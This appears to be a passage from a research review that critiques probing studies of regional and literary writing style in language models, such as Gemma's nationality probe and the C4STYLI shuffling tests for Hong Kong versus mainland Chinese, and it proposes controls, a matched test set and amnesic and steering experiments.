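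Jackson and colleagues conclude that Gemma encodes rhetorical patterns that differ between cultures but don't clearly appear in its writing. They acknowledge that a probe can't show whether the model uses these patterns. But the results may not show rhetorical patterns at all.

### Was the probe reading the persona?

The persona was in the prompt when Gemma wrote each text, so the word "British" could affect the hidden state of every later token, even if the text never mentioned Britain. Excluding the prompt's hidden states from the average doesn't remove this influence.

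Label reading explains most of the results. It explains why the probe succeeded although the texts showed no reliable difference, and why role and medium, which were also in the persona, were easy to read and peaked at the same layer as nationality. It also explains the transfer between prompt families. The researchers take this transfer as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, but all three families used the same six persona clauses and differed only in the rest of the prompt.

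The weak transfer from base to theory doesn't contradict this. The new topics may have shifted all the hidden states in one direction, so that the probe assigned most of the texts to one nationality. Its accuracy would then fall towards 50% even if the British and Chinese texts were still well separated. Reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on the probe's decision threshold, would show whether this happened.

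Research on other models shows how strongly a persona affects hidden states. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, gave 17 models the same 100 questions, preceded by different instructions, and compared the hidden states with those produced by the questions alone. In the 14 smaller models, instructions to adopt a persona clearly changed the hidden states in half of the layers on average, while safety instructions of similar length did so in 7%. A linear classifier could also identify the type of instruction from the hidden states at every layer.

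Researchers sometimes deliberately train probes to detect traces of earlier text in hidden states. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) builds lie detectors by placing the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then training a probe to tell which instruction preceded it. Because the statement is identical, the probe must rely on what the instruction left in the hidden states. The nationality probe could have worked the same way.

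*Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) suggests that a model keeps attending to a style label in its prompt as it writes. The researchers trained a model to imitate novelists, each identified by a tag in the prompt. While the model was writing, its attention to the tag was close to the baseline in the earliest layers and much higher in the middle and upper ones. We would expect this from a model that follows a request for a style, including one that uses the label to activate a real representation of that style. A probe would struggle to distinguish the label from the representation while the label is still in the prompt.

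Jackson and colleagues ran controls that don't address whether the probe reads the persona. They subtract the accuracy on shuffled labels from the accuracy on the real labels and call the difference selectivity, citing Hewitt and Liang. But a probe that reads the persona would also fall to chance when the labels are shuffled among the texts.

A control task for this study would assign the random labels to personas. There are ten ways to divide the six personas into two groups of three, and only one separates the nationalities. The other nine are arbitrary, such as grouping the British student with two of the Chinese personas. If the probe learned those groupings as easily as nationality, it would probably be recognising individual persona clauses. Better performance on nationality would suggest that the hidden states for the British personas have something in common, although this could just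 reflect the word "British".

The more important check is to remove the persona. Researchers could feed each finished text back into Gemma without the original prompt, record the hidden states again, and train and test a new probe on them. If its accuracy fell to chance, the first probe was almost certainly relying on the persona. If the new probe did better than a good word baseline, Gemma would be detecting something in the texts themselves. Running the original probe on the new hidden states would also show whether both probes depend on the same direction, though a low score could just mean that removing the prompt had shifted all the states. There seem to be no published results from any of these checks.

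Even a positive result would apply only to British and Chinese writing as Gemma generates it. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the generated texts with articles written by people. A probe trained on the generated texts and tested on matched British and Chinese articles would show whether generated and human writing have anything in common.

### Why was the word baseline worse than guessing?

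Random guessing would have identified nationality about half the time. The word baseline was right for only 37% of the texts, or about 80 of 216, which is too far below half to be chance. The researchers treat this low score as evidence that the hidden states contain much more information than the words, but it more likely results from how they divided the texts.

Each template produced six texts on the same subject, three British and three Chinese, which may have been nearly identical. The researchers describe splitting the texts at random with balanced labels, without keeping each template's texts together. When a British text was held out for testing, many of the other two British and three Chinese texts from its template would therefore have been in the training set. There, the template's typical words would have appeared slightly more often under the Chinese label, so the classifier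 would have used them to label the British text Chinese. The same would have happened in reverse for Chinese texts.

The probe had the same problem and still reached 97%, so the signal in the hidden states must be strong. But the 60-point gap between the probe and the baseline is misleading. A fair comparison would keep all six texts from a template together when splitting the data, which should raise the baseline to at least about 50%, and possibly considerably higher.

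One possible reason is spelling. Among the examples of distinctive words, "recognised" is on the British list, while "globalization" and "specialized" are on the Chinese one. If Gemma used British spelling more often for British personas, the ending "-ised" would be a surface cue. A word baseline has to learn each such word separately, but a baseline that uses character sequences could learn the ending and apply it to new words. A few examples don't establish a pattern, but a character baseline would be easy to run.

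The comparison of whole texts also cannot rule out a difference. Around the selected tokens, the rates of hedges and boosters differed by about one percentage point. With roughly 870 sentences for each nationality, the test had a good chance of detecting a difference in hedges only if it was at least about 3.5 points. The researchers also tested only certain kinds of grammar and stance in these sentences, and a text can reveal its prompt in other ways. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tells models to write without revealing a secret word from the prompt, and finds that another model can still detect the word's influence on the writing.

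The differences around the selected tokens are less convincing than they look, because the researchers chose those tokens with a nationality probe. A search of 270 texts for the places that best separate two groups will tend to find features that differ there, even if the groups are alike overall. The observations also come from six layers, so the same word may count several times, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Testing the same features on new texts, with the probe already fixed, would show which differences are real.

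### Literary style in a prompt

Studies of literary style avoid the persona problem because the model reads finished books. In *What's in a prompt?* (Sarfati, Moller and colleagues, 2025), researchers cut novels into passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded the hidden state of each passage's last token. Using hidden states from Meta's small model Llama 3.2 1B, a linear classifier could distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with more than 90% accuracy when the passages were long enough and the hidden states came from deep enough layers. A small neural network identified which of 13 books a passage came from with 75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing. The study covers individual rather than regional style, but the same methods apply to both.

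The researchers' main evidence that the network picks up style is that it often confused books by the same author. It mixed up Woolf's *Night and Day* and *The Voyage Out* about 45% of the time, but confused her books with those of other authors only about 2% of the time. For Jane Austen's three novels, the figures were 37.5% and 1.5%. If the network relied only on plots and characters, it should have told an author's books apart.

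The exceptions weaken this argument. The network confused Herman Melville's *Moby Dick* and *Pierre* only 6.6% of the time, and two books by Mark Twain 13.3% of the time. *Moby Dick* is about whaling and *Pierre* is a family drama set largely on land, whereas Austen's novels share a social world. The network may therefore have relied heavily on subject matter. It also trained and tested on passages from the same books, so it could learn the characters' names. A better test of style would be to train it on one novel each by Woolf and Austen, then test it on different novels by both.

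To control for subject matter, Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction on the same six topics. Linear classifiers on Llama's hidden states could still tell the two models' writing apart. The topics can't explain this, but each model may have used certain names or phrases more often, which a word count would also catch. The study didn't compare these classifiers with one trained on the text alone, so it doesn't show how much Llama's processing added. After the researchers shuffled all the tokens in passages by Eliot and Woolf, a classifier still told the two writers apart with 97% accuracy, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough.

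A probe trained to tell Gustave Flaubert from Victor Hugo in French worked about as well on English translations of the same novels, with around 80% accuracy in both languages. Accuracy was only about 64% on pairs that included Émile Zola. French and English share few ordinary words, so the probe must rely on something the model represents similarly in both languages. That could be style, but translation also preserves names and subject matter. Repeating the test with the names removed, on novels the probe wasn't trained on, would come closer to showing that the model has a shared representation of style.

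### Are later layers more abstract?

The classifiers for Eliot and Woolf worked better in deeper layers, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign that style is an abstract feature. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that Gemma distinguishes nationalities first by word choice and later by more abstract patterns, because differences in vocabulary were strongest at layer 10 and the probe did best at layer 18. However, they examined individual tokens at only six layers, and differences in modifiers were strongest at layers 2 and 30, which fits this progression less neatly.

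This reasoning assumes that information about the words fades as a text passes through the layers and that more abstract properties replace it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this on several models, including versions of Gemma 3. At each layer they trained a linear probe to identify the input token from its hidden state. The probes were most accurate in the first layers and least accurate around the middle. Accuracy rose again in later layers, then fell near the end. A probe at a late layer may therefore have better access to the words than one in the middle.

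Another test used sets of three sentences to check whether hidden states reflect wording or meaning. For example, a set might contain "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "The cat fled from the dog", and "The cat chased the dog", which has the same words as the first but a different meaning. A layer passes if the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. Errors caused by shared words were most common around the middle layers and became less common in later ones, but never disappeared. Individual words were also hardest to identify around the middle, so hidden states can group texts by shared wording even when a linear probe has trouble recovering the words.

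The nationality probe used layer 18 of Gemma's 35, about halfway through the model, in the region where Rizwan and colleagues found both words and meaning hardest to decode. The probe may have relied less on individual words there than it would have near the beginning. But its success isn't evidence of an abstract style, especially since the persona was still in the prompt.

Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also be misleading. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%). But selectivity was lower for the first layer (26.0 against 31.4), so its lead in accuracy may have come from easier access to the words. Conditional probing addresses this by also giving the probe the words at every layer. When Hewitt and colleagues did this, the first layer still had more part-of-speech information,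 but its lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. In RoBERTa, a later model, the part-of-speech information that seemed to disappear in deeper layers was the part the words already supplied, and the rest persisted through many more layers.

The same method could show where a model adds information about regional style. At every layer, researchers would give the probe a slogan's words and character sequences along with the hidden states, then look for the layer where the hidden states reduce the loss most. A peak late in the model would be some evidence that the model builds up information about the region gradually. The added information would also have to help with slogans worded unlike any in the training set, to show that it reflects more than a few combinations of words.

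## What do scrambled, masked and conflicting texts reveal?

Researchers can test which properties of a text a probe depends on by altering the text, running it through the model again and measuring how the probe's score changes. Wang and colleagues did this with C4STYLI, and the result is their main evidence for claiming that models grasp Hong Kong style only superficially.

A logistic regression probe was trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B to separate Hong Kong texts from mainland ones. It was then tested on each text in a validation set, before and after the text's tokens were shuffled. After shuffling, the probability that the probe gave to the correct region rose or stayed close to 1 for Hong Kong texts. For mainland texts it fell sharply, in many cases from 1 to about 0.

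Wang and colleagues infer that the model recognises Hong Kong texts by isolated words, because scrambling the texts doesn't make them harder to recognise, and mainland texts by how the words fit together. If this is right, the model matches surface cues for Hong Kong but represents something closer to a style for the mainland. A more mundane explanation also fits these results.

### One shift can produce both patterns

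The probe classifies each text as "mainland" or "Hong Kong", so the two probabilities add up to 1. When the probability of "mainland" falls to 0 for a scrambled mainland slogan, the probability of "Hong Kong" rises to 1. The probe tends to label scrambled text "Hong Kong", wherever the text comes from. It would do this if scrambled text happened to resemble Hong Kong text in the model's hidden states.

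The probe's logit is its score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b* before σ turns it into a probability. The probe labels a text as Hong Kong if *z* is positive and as mainland if *z* is negative. Suppose, for example, that scrambling adds 5 to *z* for every text.

| | *z*, intact | Probability of correct region | *z*, scrambled | Probability of correct region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong text | 3 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.9997 |
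| Mainland text | −3 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.12 |

For the mainland text, the logit for the correct region is −*z*, so it falls from 3 to −2. The probability of the correct region therefore stays near 1 for the Hong Kong text and falls towards 0 for the mainland text, as in the C4STYLI results. Yet the probe has lost no information about region, because the two texts' *z* values are still 6 apart and moving the dividing line from 0 to 5 would sort both correctly.

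If Wang and colleagues are right, the Hong Kong text would stay at a logit of about 3 while the mainland text rose from −3 to 2, shrinking the gap from 6 to 1. A plot of logits would distinguish the two cases, but a plot of probabilities would barely do so, because logits of 3 and 8 both give probabilities near 1.

More generally, let *s* be the shift that scrambling causes in any text, and let *k* be the evidence for the correct region that a text loses with its word order. The logit for the correct region then changes by

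Hong Kong: *s* − *k*<sub>HK</sub>

Mainland: −*s* − *k*<sub>CN</sub>

This gives two measurements and three unknowns. Wang and colleagues in effect assume that *s* is zero, but their results don't fit that assumption well. They call the increase for Hong Kong texts "paradoxical", which it would be if scrambling only removed information, but a shift towards Hong Kong would produce such an increase.

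The scores near 0 are also hard to explain by a loss of structure alone. If scrambling only removed evidence, the probe should give each region a probability close to its share of the training data. The probability of mainland origin would then be about 50% for a mainland title and perhaps 30% for a mainland slogan, since about 70% of the slogans come from Hong Kong. A score near 0 means that the scrambled mainland text has features the probe strongly associates with Hong Kong.

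Because the probe has only two classes, it could be labelling texts as Hong Kong by default whenever it finds no mainland structure. It would then label any scrambled text as Hong Kong, including one from Taiwan or a washing machine manual, and its high scores for scrambled Hong Kong texts would no longer show that it had recognised Hong Kong words.

### Does scrambled text resemble Hong Kong text?

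The shift may point towards Hong Kong because Hong Kong slogans, like scrambled text, are often unfamiliar to Qwen3. The slogans mix Cantonese, English and transcribed speech, while most of the Chinese text in Qwen3's training data is presumably standard written Chinese. A probe could therefore separate many of them by how unfamiliar they are to the model.

Evidence from English suggests that dialect and damaged text affect models in similar ways. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with the same texts in Standard American English. It also used copies of the standard texts damaged by swapping, dropping or inserting characters or changing the capitalisation. AAVE raised the models' uncertainty about the next token by an average of 0.29 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the damage raised it by 0.22 nats. Translation into other languages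 hardly changed the uncertainty.

Yang also compared gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to a model's weights. The gradients for an AAVE text and its standard version had a cosine similarity of 0.35. Dropping 15% of the characters from the standard text gave almost the same value, 0.36. The gradients for two unrelated standard texts were more similar, at 0.57.

In the same study, a linear classifier distinguished AAVE from Standard American English with at least 99% accuracy in all nine models. This suggests that the models' hidden states encode the dialect, but the classifier may partly detect that a text is unusual, since Yang doesn't report testing it on damaged standard text.

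Dialect only partly resembles noise. In the last layer, dialect texts stayed closer to their standard versions than texts altered in most other ways did, and AAVE lowered the models' accuracy on reasoning problems by about 3 points, more than any kind of damage did. Cantonese may also behave differently from AAVE. Still, the results suggest a simple control for C4STYLI: adding typing errors to mainland slogans and checking whether the probe starts to classify them as Hong Kong slogans.

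A second control would compare only Hong Kong and mainland slogans that are equally predictable to Qwen3-8B, measured by the average probability it gives each token. If the probe only detects how unfamiliar a text is, its accuracy on these slogans should fall to chance.

Scrambling text can also activate neurons that intact text does not. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sorts the neurons in two models by whether they respond to normal text, to text with shuffled words, or to both. Those that respond only to shuffled text are about as informative about a language's family, grammar and sounds as those that respond only to normal text. A probe trained on intact slogans has had little chance to learn how such neurons relate to region, so its answers on scrambled slogans could easily shift in an arbitrary direction.

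### Checks that would separate the explanations

The easiest check needs no new texts. Researchers would use the logits for the scrambled texts alone to calculate how often a Hong Kong text scores higher than a mainland one. If scrambling shifts every logit by the same amount, this rate should be the same as for intact texts.

To measure the shift directly, researchers could scramble neutral texts, such as weather reports and product instructions without regional wording, converted to the same script as the slogans. If scrambling raises the logits of these texts by 5 on average, researchers can subtract 5 from the scores of the scrambled slogans and see how much of the difference between the regions remains.

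Another check is to train a new probe on scrambled texts. This matters because, as O'Connor and Andreas (2021) explain in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, a model may do worse on altered text either because the alteration removed information or because the model has never seen such text. They trained small language models on Wikipedia passages after altering the earlier part of each one, then compared them with a model that saw the alterations only in testing. For the models trained on altered passages, deleting every word except nouns removed only 20% of the usable information for predicting the text soon after the altered part. Deletions of this kind did much more harm to the model that hadn't trained on them.

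If a probe trained on scrambled slogans classifies mainland ones nearly as well as the original probe classifies intact ones, then word order contributed little. A poor result would be less clear, because Qwen3-8B was trained mostly on intact text and may not encode the information left after scrambling in a form that a simple probe can use.

Milder shuffles would show how much reordering it takes to change a probe's answer. Swapping the halves of 喝酒不开车 开车不喝酒 gives 开车不喝酒 喝酒不开车, which is still grammatical and still a balanced rule. A probe that responds to the balance should give the same answer after this swap, but a different one once the words within each half are out of order.

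| Check | If scrambling shifts every text towards Hong Kong | If the probe reads mainland style from word order |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the scrambled texts by logit | The regions separate as well as before | The regions separate much less well |
| Scramble neutral text | It moves towards Hong Kong by the same amount | It moves little |
| Train a new probe on scrambled text | It recognises mainland texts again | It still does badly on mainland texts |
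| Shuffle more mildly | Both regions move together, further as the damage grows | Mainland texts move when their structure breaks, and Hong Kong texts stay put |

If both effects are present, the results would fall between the two columns. Wang and colleagues report none of these checks.

The effect of shuffling also depends on the length of the text and the unit shuffled. Randomly shuffling a text of *n* tokens leaves any given pair of neighbours together and in order with probability 1/*n*. A five-token title keeps about 20% of its neighbouring pairs on average, while a 48-token slogan keeps about 2%. Because shuffling disrupts titles much less, researchers should report the two genres separately.

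A model may also still understand a scrambled title. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gives models the scrambled characters of fixed expressions, and the models often explain the meaning correctly but fail to restore the exact order. A model that can work out what a scrambled title means can still tell that the title departs from the English one.

Shuffling tokens can break up words as well as sentences. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to find the answer to a maths problem in a scrambled chain of reasoning. They scored 62% to 90% when the words were shuffled, but two models scored 1% and 3% when the tokens were shuffled. Many Chinese words span two or more tokens, so shuffling whole words would be a better test of whether word order matters.

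### What earlier shuffling experiments found

Researchers also disagreed about the role of word order in older models. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with their words in random order. After further training on normal text for each task, these models scored on average only 3.3 points lower than one trained on normal sentences. A model trained on words drawn at random from the whole corpus scored 18 points lower. Knowing which words occur in the same sentence was evidently enough for much of what the tests measured.

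The scrambled training text still had some order, though. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words, so the pieces of each word stayed in sequence. Short sentences also kept some neighbouring words together by chance. On several harder tasks, the gap between the normal and shuffled models averaged 8.1 points. One of these tasks is to work out who "he" is in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which is impossible without knowing the order of the words.

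O'Connor and Andreas found that putting all the earlier words in random order removed 41% of the usable information for predicting the text soon afterwards, while shuffling only within groups of three words removed 14%. These were small models of English, so the percentages don't carry over to Qwen3-8B. But a model's apparent dependence on word order varies with the task, how thoroughly the words are shuffled and whether the model has trained on shuffled text.

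### Masking words in literary texts

Bhatt and colleagues masked, or blanked out, the cultural markers in stories. Researchers have used masking more carefully on English novels to find out what a model relies on when it recognises an author.

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained models to identify which of 27 novelists wrote a single sentence of 20 to 50 words, and trained other versions to identify which of five genres it came from. They withheld one novel by each author from training. On sentences from these novels, the two best models, Llama-3-8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, named the right author about 6.5 times as often as guessing would. Both models did better on new sentences from novels they had trained on, so some of what they had learned was specific to those books.

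Hicke and Mimno then altered the sentences from the withheld novels. Masking proper nouns lowered accuracy by an average of 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5. Masking stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "she", lowered it much more, but masking the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it slightly further. The larger drop therefore comes from losing so many words of any kind, and it doesn't support the long-standing view in stylometry that authors reveal themselves through stop words.

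When the words were shuffled, Flan-T5 performed worse at identifying both authors and genres than a classifier based on word counts, which shuffling doesn't affect. Hicke and Mimno conclude that the models' representations of style rely strongly on word order. They may be right, but the models had trained only on normal sentences, so the drop could partly reflect unfamiliar input.

They also checked for memorisation by asking both models who wrote each excerpt before any training on the task. Llama was right for 33% of all excerpts and 88% of those by Charles Dickens, while Flan-T5 was right for only one excerpt. Flan-T5's results are therefore better evidence about style, since altering a passage Llama remembered could lower its score by making the passage harder to recognise. The same check would be useful for Hong Kong film titles.

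In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the books of each of eight authors, then measured how well the models predicted a book they had not seen. With intact text, the models trained on the same author's other books always predicted the unseen book best. The researchers then repeated the experiment with three kinds of altered text, training new models on each kind so that the altered input would not be unfamiliar to them.

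| What remained of the text | Authors whose patterns the models reliably learned |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words, with function words blanked out | 6 of 8 |
| Function words, with content words blanked out | 5 of 8 |
| The part of speech of each word | 3 of 8 |

The difference between content words and function words was not statistically significant. Part-of-speech sequences, which preserve the order of nouns, verbs and adjectives but none of the words, distinguished few authors. So the large effect of shuffling in Hicke and Mimno's study probably doesn't come from abstract grammar alone. It may come from how authors combine particular words, or partly from the unfamiliarity of scrambled sentences.

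Content words reflect subject matter as well as style. A model trained on Herman Melville, for example, will predict words about whales. The Oz books partly control for this, because L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson both wrote about Oz. Stropkay and colleagues trained models on each author's Oz books and found that the models also matched a book set elsewhere to the right author.

Masking Chinese slogans would raise problems that masking English novels doesn't. Cantonese has its own function words, such as 唔 for 不 ("not"), so a text reduced to function words would keep some of the strongest dialect cues. The blanks could also reveal the region, because Hong Kong slogans contain far more English than mainland ones, and masking it would leave many more blanks. A fair test would mask the same number of random words in comparable mainland texts, or replace the English with ordinary Chinese.

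### When the cue and the manner disagree

Removing a cue shows whether a model needs it. Adding a cue to a text whose overall style suggests a different region shows whether the cue or the style influences the model more. There seems to be no such test for regional style, though *Structured but Silent* offers a design from another field that could be adapted.

That study classifies requests by whether they require outside information, need further processing and would change anything in the world. Each of its 220 misleading requests contains wording that suggests the wrong answer on one of these three points. One begins "The report titled 'Current Stock' lists 44 USB-C cables" and asks how many cables the report lists. "Current Stock" suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

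The procedure for making the requests is worth copying. GPT-5 wrote candidate requests from a specified correct label and misleading cue. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled each one without seeing the intended answer and checked that the wording was natural and the cue identifiable. The researchers fixed the set before testing and didn't select requests by how well the probes did on them.

On ordinary requests, the probes answered all three questions correctly 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that saw only the text. On the misleading requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text classifiers' to between 36% and 39%. The probes were still more accurate, but their drop of more than 30 points shows that they too had relied heavily on surface wording, which was not apparent from their scores on ordinary requests.

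The two drink-driving slogans show how to build a similar test for style. One could add a Cantonese reminder, 记住唔好揸车 ("remember not to drive"), to both the balanced mainland rule and the rhyming Hong Kong jingle. One could also add a mainland phrase to both, such as 交警提醒您 ("the traffic police remind you"). This gives four texts, two of which have a cue that conflicts with their manner. Suppose that a probe gave them these invented logits, where positive again means Hong Kong:

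| | Cantonese reminder | Mainland phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong manner | 4 | −1 |
| Mainland manner | 1 | −4 |

The probe responds to both the manner and the added phrase, but gives the phrase more weight. Within each column, changing the manner moves the logit by 3, while changing the phrase moves it by 5. The probe therefore follows the phrase in both conflicting texts, and its accuracy on them would be 0% if judged by manner. A probe that only matched cues would also score 0%, so researchers should report the logit differences along with the accuracy to distinguish a weak response to style from none.

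The correct answer is less certain for style than in the cable example. A balanced rule with a Cantonese reminder might be a good Hong Kong slogan. Readers from both regions would therefore have to judge the manner of each slogan before anyone adds the cue, and researchers should score the probe against that judgement.

### Matching the content and changing the genre

A model can also sort texts by topic if the topics differ between regions. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, designed a training task that discourages this. As *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains, each example has three texts: two by the same author from different conversations, and a third by someone else from the same conversation as the first. The model has to match the two by the same author, so relying on topic would usually give the wrong answer.

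Wegmann and colleagues found that this produced style representations that depended less on content than those from training with no control for topic. It also worked better than controlling only for the texts' broad domain. For regional style, one could start with a Hong Kong bank advertisement and ask whether a Hong Kong vitamin advertisement or a mainland bank advertisement is closer to it. The texts would still need to be free of dialect words, since Cantonese could link the two Hong Kong advertisements just as well as style could.

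Matched pairs of real slogans are hard to find, because few brands advertise the same product with the same message in both regions. Neutral rewrites are a partial substitute. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) had a language model restate each passage as plain facts, keeping its content but dropping the author's manner. They trained a small add-on to a model on these restatements and used it to find the directions in the hidden states that carry content. They then removed some of those directions before training the model on style. This improved author identification by up to 29% over the strongest existing method.

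If a classifier can identify the region from a plain summary of each slogan, then the slogans' content indicates their region, and the classifier's accuracy shows how strongly. This would be an upper estimate, because the summaries may keep traces of the original wording.

A test of transfer should withhold cues as well as genres. For example, researchers could remove every title that contains 無敵 ("invincible") or 奇兵 ("wonder soldiers") from the training set, then test the probe only on those titles with the two words masked, so that it has to rely on something else. They should also keep whole product types out of training, just as *Structured but Silent* trained its probes on examples from 20 subject areas of one dataset and tested them on five others.

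The noise control would still be necessary even if a probe transferred well between genres. If Hong Kong texts are less familiar to the model in every genre, a probe that detects unfamiliar text will transfer from titles to slogans without detecting Hong Kong style.

### A test set for Hong Kong and mainland style

These controls work best together because each rules out a different explanation. A single test set could combine them, with 200 briefs each for film titles, public-service slogans and insurance advertisements. A slogan brief would state the message and the audience. A title brief would give the English title and plot of a film not yet released in Chinese, so that no model could have memorised the answer.

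For each brief, one writer from Hong Kong and one from the mainland would write a text for readers in their own region. Both would use standard written Chinese, without dialect words, English or place names, and keep to a similar length. The instructions should not mention regional style, since writers might then exaggerate it. At least 20 writers from each region should take part, and the probe should be tested on writers left out of its training data, so that it can't succeed by recognising individuals. An editor from each region would then remove any remaining telltale words, and all the texts would be converted to simplified characters.

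The drink-driving slogans can illustrate the versions, although a real test set would need new texts.

| Version | Mainland text | Hong Kong text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 喝酒不开车 开车不喝酒 | 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎 | Tests for style without obvious cues |
| Cantonese reminder | 喝酒不开车 开车不喝酒 记住唔好揸车 | 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎 记住唔好揸车 | Conflicts with the mainland manner |
| Mainland phrase | 喝酒不开车 开车不喝酒 交警提醒您 | 喝得醉醉 撞得碎碎 交警提醒您 | Conflicts with the Hong Kong manner |
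| Halves swapped | 开车不喝酒 喝酒不开车 | 撞得碎碎 喝得醉醉 | Changes the order but keeps the pattern |
| Words shuffled | 开车喝酒不 喝酒开车不 | 得碎碎喝 撞醉醉得 | Destroys the order but keeps the words |
| Typing error | 喝酒不开车 开车不喝久 | 喝得醉醉 撞得岁岁 | Makes the text unusual without changing the region |

The typing errors replace one character with another that sounds the same in Mandarin. Each brief would also have a neutral statement, such as 酒后请勿驾车 ("please do not drive after drinking"), in intact and shuffled form. Comparing the two would show how far shuffling alone moves a text towards either region.

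The main score would compare the two texts written from the same brief:

*D* = *z*(Hong Kong text) − *z*(mainland text).

A probe that detects the regional manner should give a positive *D* for most pairs, and one that doesn't should do so for about half. With 200 pairs, a result of 60% would be nearly three standard errors above chance. If scrambling shifts both texts by the same amount *s*, the shift cancels out:

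(*z*<sub>HK</sub> + *s*) − (*z*<sub>CN</sub> + *s*) = *D*.

In the invented example with a constant shift, *D* stays at 6 after scrambling, but in the version that fits Wang and colleagues' interpretation, it falls from 6 to 1. The same subtraction removes the effect of a phrase added to both texts, if the phrase affects both equally.

Researchers could train one probe on the existing C4STYLI texts. They could train others on two of the three new genres at a time and test each on the genre left out. They should run a surface-text baseline through the same tests. Companies don't give outsiders access to the hidden states of closed models, but researchers could still show those models each pair of texts and ask which one comes from Hong Kong.

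Readers from both regions should answer the same question as the probe, without knowing who wrote the texts. If they choose correctly for 85% of the plain pairs, which have no dialect, English or place names, and the probe does so for only 50%, the texts still contain regional style that the probe failed to detect. If the readers also do no better than chance, taking out those cues has removed whatever made the texts sound regional, and the probe's failure would not be evidence about whether the model encodes regional style.

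## Do a model's outputs depend on the cultural information inside it?

A model may never use the regional information that a probe finds in its hidden states. Later layers compute an output by multiplying the numbers in a hidden state by weights and adding the results. Suppose a direction *d* leads from typical mainland texts to typical Hong Kong ones, and *u* is the list of weights behind some output. If *u* · *d* = 0, moving the hidden state any distance along *d* leaves that output unchanged, even though a probe can read the region perfectly from the hidden state.

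Harding's test of use, erasing the information and checking the output, can settle this. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) had already worked out a way to run such a test in *Amnesic Probing*, named for making a model forget one property. For region, one would take a trained probe with weights *w* and subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

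Now *w* · *h*′ is zero for every text, so the probe gives them all the same answer. A new probe might still identify the region from another direction, so researchers remove that one too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Then they run the rest of the model on what is left. Removing any direction does some damage, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. When Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT, a property's probe score was a poor guide to how much removing the property worsened the model's word predictions.

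No one seems to have published a test of this kind for Hong Kong and mainland style, but researchers have run such tests for dialects and cultural knowledge by removing part of a model's internal state or adding to it.

### Pushing Arabic models towards a dialect

Of these studies, the one most closely related to style is about Arabic. Arabic speakers talk in regional dialects, but most Arabic training text is in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written language. Models therefore tend to answer in MSA even when someone writes in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in two models built for Arabic, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, without retraining them.

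They started from everyday sentences in both MSA and the dialect of a particular city, with 12,000 pairs for Cairo and 2,000 for Riyadh. They ran each sentence through the model as if the model had written it, averaged its hidden states at one layer, and computed the mean difference:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [ *h*(*s*ᵢ in dialect) − *h*(*s*ᵢ in MSA) ].

This is the steering vector for the dialect. They add it, scaled by α, at that layer while the model writes its first 30 tokens. The two sentences in each pair have the same meaning, so their topics should largely cancel out. A vector made from C4STYLI's unmatched slogans could also capture differences in topic.

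They also tried something more local. A neuron, in this work, is a single unit inside a layer, and each one contributes a fixed direction to the hidden state in proportion to its activation. For every neuron, the researchers measured how often it was active in each variety of Arabic, scaled these rates to add up to 1, and computed their entropy:

−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

A low-entropy neuron responds mostly to one or a few varieties. The neurons selected for any one dialect made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the total. To strengthen the dialect, these neurons' activations were multiplied by 2 in ALLaM and by 4 in Fanar.

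Two annotators for each dialect then rated the answers to prompts in that dialect, without knowing which model wrote them. Their average authenticity scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Model and dialect | No intervention | Neurons amplified | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
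| ALLaM, Syrian | 2.6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

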